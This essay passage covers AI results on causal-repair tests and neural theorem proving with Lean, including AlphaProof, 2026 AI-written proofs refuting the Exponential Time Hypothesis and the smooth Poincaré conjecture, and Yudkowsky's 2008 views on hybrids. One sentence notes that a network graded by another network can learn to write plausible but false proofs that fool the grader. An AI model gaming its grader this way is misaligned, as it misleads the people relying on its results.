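|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
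| The observed correlation points the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each kind, with three attempts at each. Still, GPT-6 Astra often succeeded where the correlation was misleading, as it is with the drug. It can't have been repeating what people had written about these systems, because nobody had written about them.

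A short program using an older method repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The program ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them. Much of the difficulty was in choosing what to test. In a companion test where the question named the cause and effect to investigate, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one version of the software that ran them.

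Record-keeping also affected performance. Under the standard rules, a model received only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, it scored 56% on repairing and explaining, up from 41% in its first run.

Once a model had tried a repair that worked, it recommended that repair 95% of the time. But the models correctly explained the causes for only 55% of the working repairs. They can therefore fix a system without understanding it, much as Yudkowsky's critics say people built the models without understanding them.

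## 2024 to 2026: neural networks that write proofs and logic that checks them

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that logic is better suited to checking a proof than to finding one, and he pitied people who proposed combining logic with neural networks. Since then, AI developers have built systems in which a network suggests the steps of a proof and a logic program checks them. Such systems have settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

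### A proof that a computer can check

The logic program is usually Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. That purpose was close to Yudkowsky's example of proving that a chip multiplies correctly. Mathematicians then adopted Lean. Peter Scholze, for instance, wanted to convince himself that one of his own proofs was right. Large projects like this needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

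A small example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. With Lean's main library of mathematics loaded, this is a complete proof:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  have a : 0 ≤ (x - 1)^2 := sq_nonneg (x - 1)
  have b : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg a b
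```

1. The first line states the theorem. It introduces a real number x, gives the name h to the assumption that x is at least −1, and puts the claim after the last single colon.
2. The second line factorises the polynomial and names the equation e. The command "ring" is a small program that confirms such equations by multiplying out both sides.
3. The third line cites a library theorem that squares are never negative.
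4. The fourth line states that x + 1 isn't negative either. The command "linarith" derives this from h by adding and subtracting inequalities.
5. The fifth line uses e to replace the polynomial in the claim with its factorised form.
6. The last line cites the theorem that two numbers that aren't negative have a product that isn't negative, which completes the proof.

If the second line had (x − 1)(x + 1)² on the right, Lean would report an error, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and that product is −1. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe giving a proof with this mistake to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asking for a Lean version. The chatbot found the right factors and returned a correct proof, so Lean's check showed that the theorem was true, but not that the original argument was sound.

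Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. If someone typed 1 in place of −1 in the first line, the rest of the proof would still work, but the theorem would no longer cover the numbers between −1 and 1. Somebody has to read the statement and confirm that it's the intended one.

### How a network finds the steps

A blind search for a twenty-step proof with ten options at each step would face 10²⁰ possible sequences. A network that picked the right step 90% of the time would complete the proof in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of attempts, so it would need about eight attempts on average.

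A step-by-step prover starts from the statement. The network suggests several next lines, with a probability for each, and Lean runs them, rejecting many with an error. The others change what remains to be proved, as the fifth line above does. The network estimates how promising each new position is, and the program explores the best ones first until nothing remains to be proved. Gradient descent then makes the network more likely to suggest the steps that worked, and the program goes on to other theorems. Some provers instead write a whole proof at once and use Lean's error messages to revise it.

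Lean is unusually good at providing rewards for reinforcement learning because it checks whether a proof is valid, however persuasive the proof looks. Human graders are slower, and a network graded by another network can learn to write plausible but false proofs that the grader accepts.

### AlphaProof at the Olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. It is modelled on AlphaZero, the company's earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A prover has no opponent, so it needs many theorems to practise on. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe using a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. In their test, the translator succeeded on the first attempt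 60% of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still useful for training, because it is a mathematical statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof continues training while it works on the hardest problems. It generates many variants of a problem, trains on them, and returns to the original. For the polynomial above, a variant might change a coefficient or consider only positive x.

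Google DeepMind (2024) tested the system on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

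Yudkowsky's remark about logic describes this system well. Lean checked every step, but most of the steps came from the network. The others came from commands such as "ring" and "linarith", ordinary symbolic programs that fill in small stretches of a proof by themselves. Symbolic methods can therefore construct proofs when the problem is narrow enough for a reliable procedure.

### What Lean checked in 2026

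In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

One reason others didn't is that steps people find obvious can be the most laborious to formalise. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), another Computational Complexity post, gives an example from the theory of randomised algorithms. Anthropic's Claude formalised the difficult probabilistic argument without much trouble. But the proof also required showing that a computer can combine some answers with XOR and OR in a reasonable time. This was so obvious that the blog's earlier write-up hadn't mentioned it, yet it was very complicated to prove in Lean. OpenAI released one of the missing Lean proofs before the post was published.

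Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Computer scientists had assumed since 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero, and hundreds of papers relied on this. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, gives the running time that OpenAI's paper proves. Apart from a factor that hardly matters here, it is

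2^O(n × log log n / √log n).

The O allows a constant multiplier. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Ignoring constants, when the base-2 logarithm of n is 2³², the exponent is n/2,048 in the paper and n/64 in Lean. Both fractions keep shrinking as n grows, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result with this weaker bound. He also calculated that the paper's fastest algorithm simply tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That is far more than any computer could store, so the discovery matters for theory but has no direct practical use.

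Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, but for an idealised machine that isn't quite the ordinary computer described in its paper. OpenAI's proof has the same gap. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that an independent programmer, Carlos Toledo, used Claude to write further Lean proofs connecting the two kinds of machine, although some of the connecting steps are still in prose.

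In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space that can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly. A matching can be continuous without being smooth. For example, matching each number x on a line with x³ is continuous in both directions, but the reverse direction is the cube root, whose graph is vertical at zero, so it isn't smooth there. Matching x with itself is smooth in both directions. An "exotic" sphere can be matched continuously with the ordinary sphere, but no matching between them is smooth in both directions.

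One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that is what the Lean proof establishes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) lists some of the companion results that it leaves out:

| Result | What Lean checked | What the papers add |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI | The hypothesis is false, with a slightly slower algorithm | The faster running time |
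| Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic | The main theorem, for an idealised machine | The running time on an ordinary computer |
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture, OpenAI | At least one exotic sphere exists | Infinitely many exist, and the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant |

### A checked theorem and an unchecked argument

The Lean proof about the exotic sphere also takes a different route from the main paper. The paper distinguishes the spheres with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts solutions to certain equations from physics. In September OpenAI had announced a proof that a solution to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found smaller differences between that paper and its Lean proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra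 derivatives of a function, but the closest estimate in Lean requires five. Lean confirms the final theorem, but this doesn't show that every step in the paper is right.

This is because an automated prover looks for any sequence of steps that finishes the proof, whether or not a person argued that way, as *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains. The paper proposes splitting a written proof into segments and formalising each separately, and demonstrates this on Euclid's geometry.

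Because of detachment, people can use the result that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false without remembering the proof. But to understand why it is false, they have to follow an argument, and knowing that the proof passed Lean's check helps little with that.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers every possible text, including very ambiguous ones, so it doesn't imply that a particular short statement is hard to check. Leech and colleagues point out that one of OpenAI's most important theorems, about the prime numbers, can be stated in only nine lines of Lean using a standard library definition.

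The problem is more serious for Yudkowsky's idea that an AI could prove that changes to its own code preserve its goals. Networks can now write very long proofs, which removes one obstacle, but nobody has defined "good for people" as precisely as mathematicians have defined an exotic sphere.

### Who gets the credit

Marcus has claimed vindication for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. AlphaProof readily supports his claim, because a network by itself can produce a convincing proof with a hidden mistake, and a program built on explicit rules removes that risk. One reader of his newsletter wrote that the combination "clearly resolves the frailty of neural-net only approaches". AlphaProof also needed Lean to learn as it did, because the results of Lean's checks were its training signal.

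Others see Lean as a tool that a network uses, much as a person uses a calculator. Google DeepMind itself supplied strong evidence for this view in July 2025, when it announced that a version of its Gemini model had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad with 35 points. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI's October release also supports this view, since its model produced papers for hundreds of problems and more than half had no complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The model could often find proofs without a formal check, but it made mistakes of the kind that Lean prevents. These figures don't measure how much Lean contributed to the model's training.

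Some enthusiasts for networks go too far in the other direction and conclude from a network's success at a task that symbols are useless for it. Hinton, for example, said in his Turing Award speech that the success of machine translation was the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. But networks write good programs in Python, which is as symbolic as Lean.

The 2008 account fits better with the view of Lean as a tool. Yudkowsky thought that choosing the next inference required mathematics other than logic, and gradient descent turned out to provide much of it. He didn't predict that, and he would have been surprised by how well large networks choose inferences. Success at writing proofs is also weak evidence for the broader neurosymbolic claim that general intelligence needs explicit symbols, because premises in mathematics have no exceptions. Lean can check that "Tweety flies" follows from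 "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", but it can't determine whether Tweety is an ostrich and therefore an exception to the first premise.

### Was he wrong to mock hybrids?

Yudkowsky mocked people for combining logic and neural networks because both were famous. AlphaProof's builders had a better reason. Networks are good at guessing but unreliable, so their guesses need to be checked by logic, which is reliable but bad at guessing. Minsky had given another reason in 1990, arguing that a mind should switch to a different way of representing a problem when it gets stuck with the first.

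Yudkowsky's mockery was poor advice. He gave "logical and neural-net components" as his example of a failed attempt at originality, and made no exception for systems that divide the work sensibly between the two. A student who followed this advice in 2008 would have avoided a combination that later worked extremely well.

The success of these hybrids doesn't show that logic and neural networks are the two halves of AI. AlphaProof also depends on a tree search, which selects the positions to explore, and on reinforcement learning, which uses the results of Lean's checks to improve later guesses. The search came from game-playing programs, and reinforcement learning has roots in psychology and control engineering. A designer who had considered only how to join a logic program to a neural network would have left out both.
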